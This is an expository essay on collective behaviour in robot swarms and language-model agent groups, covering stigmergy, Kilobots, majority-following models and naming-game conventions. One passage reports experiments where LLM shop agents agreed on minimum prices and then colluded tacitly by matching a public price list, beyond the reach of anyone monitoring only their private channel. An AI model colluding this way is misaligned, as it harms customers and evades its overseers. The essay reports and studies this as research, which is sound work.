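Replacing a teammate with a loudspeaker that plays suitable messages shows how much a design relies on agents' views of one another. In a contract net, the manager would award a crate to the loudspeaker if it made the lowest bid. In ALLIANCE, an idle robot would leave the truck to the loudspeaker until its patience ran out, and then unload the truck itself. Neither design requires a robot to have any view about what is sending the messages, so a protocol is enough. Joint intentions, SharedPlans and shared cooperative activity require such views because they are defined in terms of members' beliefs and intentions about one another.

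STEAM lies between these two groups. Tambe, like Grosz and Kraus, treats the formal theories as specifications for designers, not as programs for agents to run. A designer can think through mutual belief once and then install a rule: if a pilot's own record shows that the task is over and the team's record does not, the pilot broadcasts that the task is over. A pilot can follow that rule without reasoning about what its teammates believe. But to decide when to stay silent, it has to estimate what they already know. STEAM does this crudely, by assuming that pilots beside each other can see the same things.

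Pilots also have to notice when a teammate has stopped doing its part. This is easy when a helicopter has been destroyed, but Tambe found it much harder in simulated football, where a player has to infer from a teammate's movements whether it is running to receive a pass. His players often failed to recognise even their own teammates' failures, so the rules for replacing a failed teammate were of little use to them. In this early version, he could reuse only 38% of STEAM's rules.

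## Can machines act together without being social?

A loudspeaker could be a bidder in a contract net, but the net still needs a manager and an exchange of messages. Some groups of robots have neither. Their members have no beliefs about one another, and some cannot tell another robot from a wall, yet the groups gather scattered objects and move boxes too heavy for one robot. If this counts as acting together, Castelfranchi was wrong to say that individual action can lead to collective action only through social action.

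### Piles that nobody planned

The French biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the term *stigmergy* in 1959 to explain how termites build. A termite is more likely to add mud where other termites have already left some, so the half-finished nest guides further building. Agents that coordinate by stigmergy respond to changes that they or others have left in their surroundings, and they don't need to exchange messages. Holland and Melhuish, in *Stigmergy, Self-Organization, and Sorting in Collective Robotics*, require only that the agents can move and change their surroundings, and that the changes last long enough to affect later behaviour. Cars on a muddy track meet these requirements in a passive way, because each car deepens the ruts that steer the next one, whatever its driver intends.

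Several species of ant pile up their dead in a similar way. In one experiment, ants in an arena 50 cm across had 1,500 scattered corpses to deal with, and clusters formed within hours. Around 1990, Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues in Brussels proposed a rule that produces such piles. An agent wanders at random. If it is carrying nothing and meets an item, it picks the item up with probability

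*P*(pick up) = [*k*₁ / (*k*₁ + *f*)]².

If it is already carrying an item, it drops it with probability

*P*(drop) = [*f* / (*k*₂ + *f*)]².

Here *f* is the local density of items, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants that set how sensitive the agent is to it. An agent estimates *f* from memory, dividing the number of items it met in its last 50 steps by 50. Deneubourg's group used 0.1 for *k*₁ and 0.3 for *k*₂, according to Ramos and Merelo's *Self-Organized Stigmergic Document Maps*. With those values, an agent behaves very differently in almost empty and crowded spots.

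| | Sparse spot | Dense spot |
|---|---|---|
| **Items met in the last 50 steps** | 1 | 30 |
| **Local density *f*** | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| **Chance of picking an item up** | 69% | 2% |
| **Chance of dropping an item** | 0.4% | 44% |

In the sparse spot, the agent picks up most of the items it meets and almost never drops one. In the dense spot, it does the opposite. The chances of picking up and dropping an item are equal when *f*, the number of items met per step, is about 0.17, or between 8 and 9 items in 50 steps. Items therefore move from sparse areas to dense ones, and every item dropped makes the next drop nearby more likely. If there are two kinds of item, the agent keeps a separate *f* for each and sorts them into separate piles. Ten simulated agents sorted 400 items of two kinds this way on a grid of 10,000 squares, though it took them 5 million steps.

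Real robots can manage with an even simpler rule. In *From Local Actions to Global Tasks*, Beckers, Holland and Deneubourg scattered 81 small pucks over a square arena 2.5 metres wide and released between one and five robots. Each robot drove straight ahead, pushing any pucks in its path with a C-shaped gripper. When it met an obstacle, it turned away through a random angle. When three or more pucks pressed on the gripper, a switch made the robot back away from them and turn in a random direction. Each robot had no memory, no radio and no information about its position.

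The robots always gathered the pucks into a single pile, although their switch could not distinguish a pile of 5 pucks from one of 50. Beckers and colleagues explain this by geometry. A robot can knock a puck loose only by clipping the edge of a pile, while a more direct hit makes the robot leave behind the pucks it is pushing. A pile of 36 pucks has about twice the radius of a pile of 9, so a robot pushing two pucks is about twice as likely to run into it and add them. Large piles therefore gain more and lose less, until only one is left.

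A group of three robots finished fastest. In a 20-minute test, a fourth robot added 20 robot-minutes of labour but caused about 100 more encounters between robots. Each encounter occupied two robots for four seconds, so the robots spent more than 13 of the extra 20 minutes avoiding collisions. A broken robot caused little disruption, because the others steered round it and soon collected its pucks.

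Even if stigmergy counts as communication, the robots don't have to be social to use it. A single robot can complete the task by responding to its own earlier work, and it responds in the same way to pucks that another robot has moved, so its ability doesn't depend on other agents. Beckers and colleagues describe stigmergy as indirect communication and point out that it has advantages over a message. A radio message reaches only the robots that are in range and free to listen, and they have to remember it until they reach the right place. A pile of pucks stays where it is and affects any robot that comes by.

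Roboticists have since used stigmergy for more complicated jobs. Holland and Melhuish's robots sorted two types of Frisbee without memory or any ability to tell where they were. Harvard SEAS's *Robotic construction crew needs no foreman* describes the TERMES robots, a termite-inspired crew that built three-dimensional structures without a supervisor or any communication.

### Jobs that need more than one robot

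Since one robot can gather all the pucks, working as a group only saves time. A better counterexample would be a job that no robot can do alone. Boing Boing's *Collective Robotics* (2001) describes robots that had to find a brightly lit box, too heavy for one robot to push, and move it to a corner marked by a spotlight. The robots had no central control, sent no explicit messages, and did not distinguish other robots from objects. They therefore fail almost every definition of social ability that applies to individual machines, including the modest requirement that an agent treat other agents differently from objects.

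The Kilobots provide stronger evidence of reliability than laboratory demonstrations usually do. In 2014 a team at Harvard had 1,024 of these robots, each about three centimetres wide, arrange themselves into shapes. A Kilobot moves using vibrating motors and exchanges infrared signals with neighbours up to 10 cm away. It can estimate a neighbour's distance but not its direction.

Every robot received the same program and a picture of the shape. The experimenters placed four "seed" robots beside the crowd to mark where the shape should begin. The seeds sent out a number that grew by one each time a robot passed it on, so each robot could estimate its distance from the seeds. Robots on the outside of the crowd moved around its edge until they reached the seeds. Once a robot could measure its distance to three robots with known positions, it could calculate its own position and check it against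 the picture. It stopped when it was about to leave the shape, or when it came up against a stationary robot with the same number.

Each of the two full-size shapes took about 12 hours. The team also ran 11 trials with smaller groups, and the robots completed the shape in every trial without human help. They also corrected some faults that the affected robot could not detect on its own. If a robot's motor jammed, for example, the distances to its neighbours did not change as they should, and the robot could restart its motors or signal others to go around it.

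The Kilobots exchange messages in an agreed format, so Wooldridge and Jennings would say they have social ability. But a Kilobot does not judge whether to answer a request, and it has no beliefs about what its neighbours want. It uses a neighbour largely as a reference point for measuring position. The Kilobots are therefore a counterexample to the claim that collective action requires sociability only if sociability takes more than exchanging messages, whereas the box-pushers are a counterexample even if messages are enough.

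### Following the light

In *Robotectonics*, Giardina, Prasath and Mahadevan (2026) built a swarm of robots that can assemble structures and take them apart. The small wheeled robots, called RAnts, have two light sensors underneath and a magnet for carrying plastic cylinders. They drive on a translucent screen. A camera follows each robot, and a projector draws a fading trail of light behind it, in place of the chemical trail an ant leaves.

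A RAnt turns towards brighter light, and it picks up or releases cylinders when the brightness passes set thresholds. A number *C* controls how closely it follows the light, from 0 (wandering at random) to 1 (following the gradient perfectly). Giardina and colleagues call *C* the cooperation parameter, although it measures a robot's response to light, not its attitude to other robots.

A robot that responds strongly enough to light gets caught in its own trail and drives in circles, much as some ants circle along a reinforced trail until they die of exhaustion. Giardina and colleagues could set the response low enough for a lone robot to escape, while several robots in the same place made enough light to trap one another. The trap then attracted more robots, and the cylinders began to accumulate. The swarm therefore starts building only where enough robots have gathered, although no robot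 counts the others. The cylinders gathered more strongly as *C* increased.

Giardina and colleagues describe the result as "exbodied intelligence", because the swarm stores information about its recent activity in the surroundings instead of in the robots. In their laboratory, though, a computer stored this information. It gave no orders, but it tracked every robot's position and maintained the trails. The projector could have drawn the trail of a robot that did not exist, and the robots would have followed it.

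### Thirty agents with the same idea

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, published in August 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes groups of language-model agents whose members acted in the same way because they were alike. These groups may seem unlikely counterexamples, since language-model agents can talk to each other. In one experiment, 30 agents based on the same model started at the same time to build a game. Eighteen of them opened a branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

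Anthropic's explanation is that agents differ only in their model, the software around it and the information they have been given. When these are the same or similar, the agents tend to act alike, even if they have a huge range of actions to choose from. Anthropic expects agents to act less uniformly outside the laboratory, where they will have different histories and will not all be Claudes, but still more uniformly than people in the same situation.

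Similarity can replace communication when agents need to make the same choice. Two identical robots that meet in an aisle will pass safely if both keep right. But similarity does harm when agents need to make different choices. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and gave them no other means of coordinating. The agents soon set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

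In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents could communicate, but they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which ruined their scores. Their similarity should have made cooperation easier. With the loading-bay scores, two agents that are certain to make the same move each get either 3 points or 1, so both should prefer to cooperate. But an agent can reason this way only if it considers what the other will do and recognises that they are alike. Agents can therefore act alike without any social ability, but to benefit from it they need at least what Castelfranchi calls weak social action.

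### Prices that matched to the penny

Likeness may also help agents collude. Anthropic had three to eight agents run competing shops in a *Bertrand* game, a standard model in which sellers compete by setting prices. All the shops paid the same wholesale price, and each agent's task was to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. After Anthropic removed every direct channel of communication, the agents still colluded by matching each other's prices to the penny on a public list.

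A simple version of the game shows how a public list of prices can be enough to keep prices high. Suppose three shops buy an item for 10 and sell it for 16, and each round 30 customers buy from the cheapest shop, or divide equally if the prices are the same. Each shop then sells 10 items and earns 60 a round. A shop that charges a penny less gets all 30 customers and earns almost 180, but if the others see the new price and cut theirs to 10, nobody earns anything from then on. With the discount factor *d* from the loading bay, keeping the price at 16 is worth 60 / (1 − *d*), which is at least 180 when *d* is two-thirds or more. With *n* shops the threshold is 1 − 1/*n*, so eight shops would need a *d* of at least 0.875.

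Like a pile of pucks, the public list is a lasting change in shared surroundings, and each agent responds to what others have left there. So agents can collude without sending messages, and someone who monitored only their private conversations would miss the collusion.

It is less clear that they can do so without social ability. An agent that keeps its price high because it expects its rivals to retaliate acts on a belief about them, and an agent that raises its price to encourage them to follow has a goal about what they will do. Castelfranchi would call the first action weakly social and the second strongly social. But a program that copied the lowest listed price would also match its rivals exactly, and we can't tell from the prices alone which of these the agents were doing. The experiment is therefore a good counterexample to definitions based on communication, but not to those based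 on beliefs about other minds.

### Is this collective action?

A defender of the thesis can accept these results and say they show collective behaviour but not collective action. Rocha (2002), in *Fostering Cooperation among Intelligent Machines*, makes such a distinction. Designers can give a robot explicit goals to reason about, or behaviours that serve a purpose the robot does not represent. Rocha argues that robots sharing either kind of purpose cooperate intentionally only if they also intend to act together or have a commitment to joint activity.

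This reply works well for the agents that chose the same branch name. The pattern was striking, but nobody was trying to produce it and it served no purpose. The crowded job queue is similar, since each agent was trying to get its own jobs done and the group as a whole had no goal.

The reply is less convincing for the heavy box. Two or more robots have to push it at the same time, and it reaches its target. Most observers who did not know how the robots were built would call that joint work. Someone who withdraws that description after seeing the circuits is changing the definition to protect the thesis.

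This leaves the question of how the box-pushers differ from a flood or a gas. *A Unified Stochastic Mechanism Underlying Collective Behavior* (Yin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares ant colonies with physical systems, whose particles also move at random but achieve no collective objective. It argues from observations of wood ants that the same statistical principle governs both, under different constraints, and that robot swarms built on this principle can cooperate with very little computation in each robot. If this is right, the difference would lie in the constraints rather than in the intelligence of the members. For robots, an engineer chooses those constraints to achieve an intended result.

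### Cooperation that no agent intends

Castelfranchi considered such cases five years before he published his thesis. In *Emergent Functionality Among Intelligent Systems*, Castelfranchi and Conte (1992) objected to theories that place society entirely in the minds of its members. They distinguished four kinds of cooperation with the example of two vandals who want to destroy the same painting.

In *accidental* cooperation, the vandals arrive at the gallery independently, and one tears the picture while the guard is distracted by stopping the other. Each vandal needed the other's action, but neither knew it. In *intentional* cooperation, they know that they need each other and plan the distraction together. In the third kind, which Castelfranchi and Conte call *out-designed*, someone else has the plan. For example, a collector who owns other works by the same artist might want to make them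 more valuable, and pay each vandal to do one part of the job. The vandals may not know about each other, or even about the collector.

*Functional* cooperation arises through selection rather than anyone's plan. A behaviour has a function in this sense if one of its unintended effects helps whatever produces the behaviour to survive or reproduce, so that the behaviour recurs. Lions' roaring persisted because of its effect on other lions. If a gazelle hears a lion roar at another lion and runs away, the warning is an accident, because saving gazelles did nothing to preserve roaring. Castelfranchi and Conte use a market as their human example. Producers want to sell and customers want useful goods, and together they weed out bad products, although neither group is trying to raise quality in general.

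Few of the machines in this section cooperate functionally. The puck-gatherers, Kilobots, RAnts and warehouse fleet are out-designed, because their designers had the plan and built the robots to carry it out. The simulated robots that evolved to share food with their clones are a better example of functional cooperation, because selection preserved the sharing and no robot intended to help. The pricing agents with a private channel colluded intentionally. Without the channel, their collusion could become functional if shop owners kept the pricing programs that earned most and replaced the rest. The high prices would then help to preserve the behaviour that caused them, even if no program or owner had meant to fix prices.

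Critics of the thesis can use functional cooperation to define cooperation in a way that excludes floods and coincidences without requiring any agent to think about another. Castelfranchi could reply that functional behaviour is itself social, and he and Conte do want one theory of social interaction that covers ants as well as people. But on that view, an ant's behaviour is social because of the history of its species. A machine would not need any social capacity before it joined a group, and the thesis would no longer describe a precondition that engineers could build in.

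### What the swarms leave to people

Only those who define collective action by joint intentions can still hold that sociability is part of its meaning. In practice, groups don't always need sociability, as the box-pushing robots and the Kilobots show. It is still plausible that sociability helps, though not with every task. When robots had to pull sticks out of the ground together, a simple signal greatly increased collaboration if there were fewer robots than sticks. With more robots, the signal helped less and sometimes did harm.

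A narrower practical claim also holds, because all these swarms depend on people for certain things, including the choice of goal. According to Harvard SEAS's *Simple Robots That Collectively Build and Excavate Are Inspired By Ants*, researchers switch the RAnts from building to dismantling by adjusting two settings, how strongly the robots follow the light and whether they deposit or remove material. People give the Kilobots a picture of the shape to form. Michael Rubenstein, one of the Kilobots' makers, said in National Geographic's *A Swarm of a Thousand Cooperative Self Organising Robots* that he wanted robots that would form a bridge when they came to water, as fire ants do, without being shown a picture of one. He called this "a whole other level of intelligence" that roboticists did not yet know how to produce.

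The puck-gathering robots do not detect when they have reached their goal, so after all 81 pucks are in one pile, they keep knocking pucks loose and bringing them back. Beckers and colleagues found they could choose where the pile formed by putting a saucer on the floor, and three robots built the pile around it in 126 minutes. When the researchers also put down a large plate, the robots were still working after 300 minutes. By then the plate was on top of most of the pucks, and the robots were slowly pushing the saucer towards it.

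Swarms are good at replacing a lost member as long as any other member can do the same work, but they are poor at repairing a plan. Suppose the box-pushers' target corner is blocked. A STEAM pilot would report that the task was impossible, and its team would reorganise. A box-pusher cannot represent the task as impossible, and the others could not detect this from the box, so the robots would keep pushing until someone switched them off. Engineers can add a rule for blocked corners but, as Tambe found, they cannot write rules for every failure in advance.

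A swarm also cannot bargain. The robots in these experiments have no competing interests, so they have nothing to bargain about, and even if they did, it would be hard to make an offer by piling up pucks. The pricing agents did have competing interests, and when they all had the same costs, matching prices was enough to settle on a common price. Dividing up the market by matching prices would be much harder, because a public price does not show which customers a shop is willing to give up. In the version with a private channel, one agent brought up dividing the market. In the first round, it told the others it was "happy to coordinate who covers which niches".

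## Can the behaviour of a group be predicted from its members?

If social ability helps machines act together, an engineer might be able to measure it in one machine and forecast what a thousand will do, under fairly strict conditions. Suppose each agent responds only to how many of the others favour each option, and all the agents respond in the same way. Then all the engineer needs to know about the agents is a single curve, which gives the chance that an agent picks an option at each level of support among the others. The engineer can measure this curve by showing one agent many different lists of the others' choices, and then calculate how a group would develop. The forecast will go wrong if it also matters who talks to whom or what the agents remember.

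### A thousand agents and two letters

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia measured such a curve for language-model agents in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), which Science Advances published in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. Each agent supported one of two meaningless options, "k" or "z", and half the group started with each. At each step, the program picked an agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents, under random names, with the option each supported, and asked which option it wanted to support. The instructions did not mention agreement and offered no reward for it. The agents had no memory of earlier steps and could not see their own previous choice.

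De Marzo and colleagues tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, all released by mid-2024. They ran groups of 50 agents 20 times, and each agent chose about ten times per run. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agents reached unanimity in every run, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never did. Llama 3 70B agents moved towards agreement but did not reach it before the runs ended. In another test, any group that failed to agree split into its two factions, and each faction started again. A group of 150 Llama 3 agents kept splitting until the pieces, one of which had 25 members, were small enough to agree.

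Weaker models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo could usually tell which option was ahead but did not follow it. When the researchers asked for the most frequent letter in a nearly balanced list of 501, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75%.

### The rule for magnets

Let *m* be the share of agents supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second. It is 0 when the group is evenly split and 1 or −1 when the group is unanimous. For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, the chance that an agent chose the first option was close to

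*P*(*m*) = ½ [1 + tanh(β*m*)].

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, with a slope of 1 at zero. De Marzo and colleagues call β the *majority force*. If β is 0, the agent is equally likely to choose either option, and if β is very large, it always joins the majority. Physicists use the same formula in a simple model of a ferromagnet, where each atom tends to line up with the average of all the others.

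To see whether a majority will grow, count a choice of the first option as +1 and a choice of the second as −1. The average choice of the next agent is then *P* − (1 − *P*), which equals tanh(β*m*). Before choosing again, a randomly picked agent had an average of *m*. So a majority for the first option tends to grow when tanh(β*m*) is greater than *m*, shrink when it is smaller, and settle when

*m* = tanh(β*m*).

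An even split, *m* = 0, always satisfies this equation. Near zero, tanh(β*m*) is almost equal to β*m*, so if β is below 1, a small majority *m* leads to a smaller average choice of about β*m*, and the majority shrinks. Larger majorities shrink too, because tanh(β*m*) rises more slowly as *m* increases. If β is above 1, a small majority grows. Because tanh never reaches 1, the majority stops growing short of unanimity, at another value of *m* that satisfies the equation. Lasting agreement therefore becomes possible when β passes 1.

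| Current support for the first option | *m* | Chance the next agent chooses it, β = 0.8 | Chance the next agent chooses it, β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 0.2 | 58% | 65% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 69% | 82% |
| 93% | 0.86 | 80% | 93% |
| 98% | 0.96 | 82% | 95% |

When β is 0.8, every majority shrinks towards an even split. When β is 1.5, a 60% majority grows and a 98% majority shrinks, and both end up near 93%, where *m* is about 0.86.

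Unanimity needs a stronger pull. In a unanimous group, the chance that the next agent dissents is roughly e^(−2β). If that chance multiplied by the number of agents, *N*, is well above 1, at least one agent is nearly always dissenting. The product falls to 1 when β is half the natural logarithm of *N*, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues reach the same threshold by calculating how much the majority fluctuates. With a β of 1.5, a group of 20 or fewer would probably become unanimous, but a group of 50 would keep a majority of 46 or 47 and almost never become unanimous.

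### A weaker pull in larger groups

A second difficulty for large groups is that most models' β falls as the group grows. De Marzo and colleagues define a model's critical group size as the size at which its falling β meets the rising threshold for unanimity. Beyond that size, the expected time to agree grows exponentially, so in practice the group never agrees. The critical size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size they tried. The evidence is thinnest for the largest groups, and in the preprint the time 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents took to agree comes from a single run.

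Models with higher scores on a general knowledge test had larger critical sizes. De Marzo and colleagues compare these sizes with Dunbar's number, an estimate that informal human groups can hold together with up to roughly 150 to 300 people. The comparison is loose because, as Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, people coordinate through relationships, language, institutions and shared goals, while these agents saw only a list of choices.

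Because a model's majority force β changes with group size, an engineer who wants a forecast for 1,000 agents has to measure β with a list of about 1,000 names. The engineer needs only one agent for this measurement and can invent the names.

### When the agents have a preference

Most real choices are not between "k" and "z", and models often favour one side. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with nine mostly newer models and 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political. They added a second number, *h*, for the agent's bias, and the group now settles where

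*m* = tanh[β(*m* + *h*)].

Suppose β is 1.5 and *h* is 0.1, so that an agent facing an evenly split group chooses the favoured option 57% of the time. The equation then has two stable solutions, and a large group can settle at either about 95% support for the favoured option or about 88% support for the other. If more than roughly 66% of the group starts out supporting the disfavoured option, the group will usually settle on it, despite its members' preference for the alternative. If *h* is greater than about 0.14, the second solution disappears, and the group settles on the favoured option wherever it starts.

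The real models behaved in much the same way. When Google's Gemma 3 27B had to choose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", groups of 50 that started evenly split always moved towards the first option. When 70% started on the second option, some runs went each way, and when 90% did, nearly all ended on the second. For "renewable energy" against "fossil fuels", the same model always returned to renewable energy. De Marzo and colleagues then used the measured values of β and *h* to predict which groups would stay on the option the model disfavoured. They tested 20 opinion pairs for each model, starting with 95% of the agents on that option, and the predicted boundary separated the groups that stayed there from those that moved away from it.

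This is strong evidence that measurements on members can forecast a group, but the forecast also requires knowing the starting majority. In another test, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that always supported "biological sex classification" to a group of 50. The group stayed on that side after the added agents were removed. The remaining 50 agents had not been modified and had no memory of the others. Only the list of current opinions, which each agent read before choosing, still reflected the added agents' influence.

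### Agreeing on a name in pairs

In those experiments every agent could see the whole group. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in Science Advances in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied agents that met only in pairs. In this *naming game*, the program paired two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they differed. Each agent could see the results of its last five meetings, but nobody told it that it belonged to a population or that its partner kept changing.

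Flint Ashery and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three Llama models, mostly in populations of 24 agents that all used the same model. At first the agents rarely matched their partners, and several letters were about equally popular. Then one letter became more popular than the rest and every agent adopted it, by the fifteenth round in all models except Llama 2. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, at a similar speed. Each agent was trying only to match its next partner, not to establish a common letter for the whole population.

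Some letters won much more often than others, even with models whose first choices showed no detectable preference. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this bias in Llama 3.1 70B by reducing the list to two letters, Q and M. In 10,000 first choices, the model picked M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with no preference. After one meeting, agents almost always repeated a letter that had matched and switched after a mismatch, and the two letters were still about equally likely. By the third meeting, agents chose M 56% of the time.

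The difference came from how the model responded to particular histories. After failing with M and then Q, an agent went back to M in 85% of cases, but after failing with Q and then M, it went back to Q in only 45%. This asymmetry appears only after two failures, so a test of the model's first choice would not have revealed it. M then turned up in more successful meetings, which made agents even more likely to choose it.

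Flint Ashery and colleagues also examined how easily a minority could overturn an established letter. They added agents that always played the other letter. The share of these agents needed to convert everyone else depended on the model and on which letter was established. It ranged from 2% with Llama 3 70B, which was one agent in a population of 48, to 67% with Llama 2. With Llama 3.1, the population sometimes abandoned the weaker letter without any committed minority. Experiments with people have supported a threshold of about 25%.

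### Did the models already know the game?

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that the agents may not have developed conventions spontaneously. The models' training data probably included research on coordination games, so the agents could be reproducing published results. When Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. Many also predicted that the players would converge. A second objection is that the simulation favours repetition after a match, so agents would be expected to keep using a successful word.

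In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues asked models whether they were facing one player or a whole population. The answer was always one player. Repeating a successful letter works well with one partner, but it does not explain agreement across a population. Different pairs succeed with different letters, so the population would stay divided if every model kept its first successful letter. A model reproducing the known solution should also have resisted the committed minorities.

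The reply is most convincing about the collective bias, since no textbook on coordination games recommends M over Q. It is less convincing about the agents' local rule of repeating what worked, which they could well have learned from such textbooks. The rule's origin matters little for forecasting, though, because an engineer can measure the rule just as easily whether a model learned it from game theorists or found it by itself.

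### More than the first choice

Flint, Baronchelli and two co-authors later took the forecast much further in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026). They gave four models the naming game with eleven pairs of socially loaded words, such as "her" and "his". An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five meetings can have 1,365 different histories, including the empty one. For each history, the researchers read off the probability that the model would produce each word. They then simulated populations from these probabilities, without running the model again. The simulations closely matched populations of real language-model agents.

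A model's preference before it interacted with others poorly predicted what a population would do. Populations sometimes strengthened the initial preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes developed one where there had been none. Single agents of all four models had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", but populations of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

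The number of agents mattered as well. For the pair "White" and "African", GPT-4o populations settled on "African" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with a hundred and practically 100% with a thousand. A few lucky matches early on can decide the result in a small population, but they average out in a large one, where the model's slight leanings decide it. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more reversed this preference, which tests on pairs alone would have missed.

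### In the agents or between them?

Conte called social intelligence an individual precondition for collective phenomena, and Castelfranchi explains joint activity by the goals in individual agents' minds. On this individualist view, researchers should study the agent's social mind. A group's behaviour may instead be caused by how its agents are connected, according to the relational view. Bülbül argues that an agent's network, its position in that network and its past interactions can all change its behaviour. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, describe collective failures that nobody can predict "from any single agent in isolation". In one of their settings, agents deliberated repeatedly under a moderator that initially opposed the majority, and the majority still swayed the decision.

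The two views conflict less than they seem to, because testing an agent "in isolation" can mean asking for its opinion when no others are present, or asking what it would choose if, for example, 30 of 49 others disagreed. The first test reveals little about how the group will behave, but the second reveals a great deal, even though it still involves only one agent. De Marzo can therefore be right on both counts when he says, in an interview with Dolan (2026) for *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, that one measured number is enough to predict how a whole group will behave and that evaluating models one at a time "tells us little" about a population.

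The experiments also differ in what a forecaster has to know besides the agents.

| Experiment | What to measure in one agent | What else the forecast needs |
|---|---|---|
| Two meaningless letters | The pull of the majority, β | The size of the group |
| Pairs of opinions | β and the bias *h* | The size of the group, the starting majority and any outside pressure |
| Naming game | The response to every possible history | The size of the population and how agents meet |

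Individualists can point out that researchers can obtain everything in the middle column by testing one agent, and that the forecast depends mostly on that column. This refutes the strongest relational claim, that nothing about single agents could predict the group. But it does not support Castelfranchi's or Conte's version of individualism, because the middle column contains probabilities of responses, not beliefs or goals. The atoms in the physicists' magnet, which nobody thinks have social minds, follow the same curve as the agents.

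The last column belongs to the relational side because nothing in it is a property of any one agent. The clearest case is the group that stayed converted after its 35 visitors had left. Its difference from an identical group that never had visitors can be explained only by its history and the opinions its agents now show one another. Individualists can correctly reply that this history works only through what each agent reads before it chooses, but what an agent reads depends on the others.

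None of these experiments tested the relational view's main claim, that the network itself can be a cause, because every agent could either see all the others or meet any of them. Suppose 50 agents with a β of 3 work in two halls of 25, and each agent sees only the choices in its own hall. Each hall will become unanimous, but in about half of runs the halls will settle on different options, leaving the whole group evenly split even though its agents have the same β as a group that agrees. A forecaster who knew everything about the agents but didn't know they were separated would be wrong about half the time.

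### Identical agents with nothing at stake

The forecasts also benefit from the fact that every group in these experiments consisted of copies of one model, so one set of measurements described all the members. A mixed population would need measurements of each model, and perhaps of how each model responds to the others. Flint and colleagues expect especially rich behaviour from such mixtures, but nobody has yet shown that the same method can forecast it.

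The measurements also depend on the wording of the prompt. De Marzo and colleagues tried five versions of their instructions in the two-letter study. Llama 3 70B responded very differently to two of them, and its choices no longer fitted the tanh curve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet departed from the curve less, and with only one version. When the options were "yes" and "no" instead of two letters, models strongly preferred "yes". A value of β therefore describes a model together with a prompt, so an engineer who rewrites the prompt should measure β again.

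A majority's influence is easy to measure when the options are arbitrary, because an agent has no reason to resist it. But models can also follow a majority that is plainly wrong. In a separate study that Dolan describes, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia asked models questions such as which of two lines matched a third. The models were always right when they answered alone, but often gave the wrong answer after reading that others had chosen it. They did this more often when the others were described as "scientists" or "judges" than as "kids" or "chatbots". A majority's influence therefore depends on who the agent thinks is in it, as well as on its size. The study with two letters could not detect this because all the names were random.

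None of the agents had anything to lose by agreeing. De Marzo expects goals or rewards to make coordination easier. This is plausible if the agents gain by making the same choice, as in the naming game, but not if each gains by letting the others do the work. We can't predict from a robot's β for two letters whether it will clear its crates from a shared loading bay. De Marzo also cautions that majority-following "says nothing about division of labor or reasoning about others' intentions".

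## How well do language-model agents work together when told to?

The agents that chose between letters had no job to do, so they had nothing to divide up. Developers who run teams of agents want them to write different parts of a program, pool what they know or share a budget. Some of these teams are already very large. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that solved this problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

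Researchers usually judge a team by comparing it with one agent that does the whole job, or with several agents that have no contact with each other. The comparison is informative only if both sides have the same job.

### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

Anthropic asked 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents all had the same instructions and access to a shared forum, and each had its own computer. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to particular sections of the code.

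With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. Coordination seems to have tripled the agents' productivity, from 3.2 flaws per million tokens to 9.9.

But the independent agents were told to search only the core of each project, and about half of the 266 flaws were elsewhere. Counting only flaws in the core, the coordinating agents found about 4.9 per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate. This figure slightly understates how efficiently the coordinating agents searched the core, because it still counts the tokens they used elsewhere. Even so, much of their advantage came from being free to search wherever flaws were easiest to find. Independent agents could have the same freedom, but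 the experiment didn't test that.

The coordinating agents divided up the work to some extent, by building their own tools and specialising in particular kinds of flaw. They missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found. The task requires little coordination, because an agent that overlooks a flaw does not damage the other agents' work.

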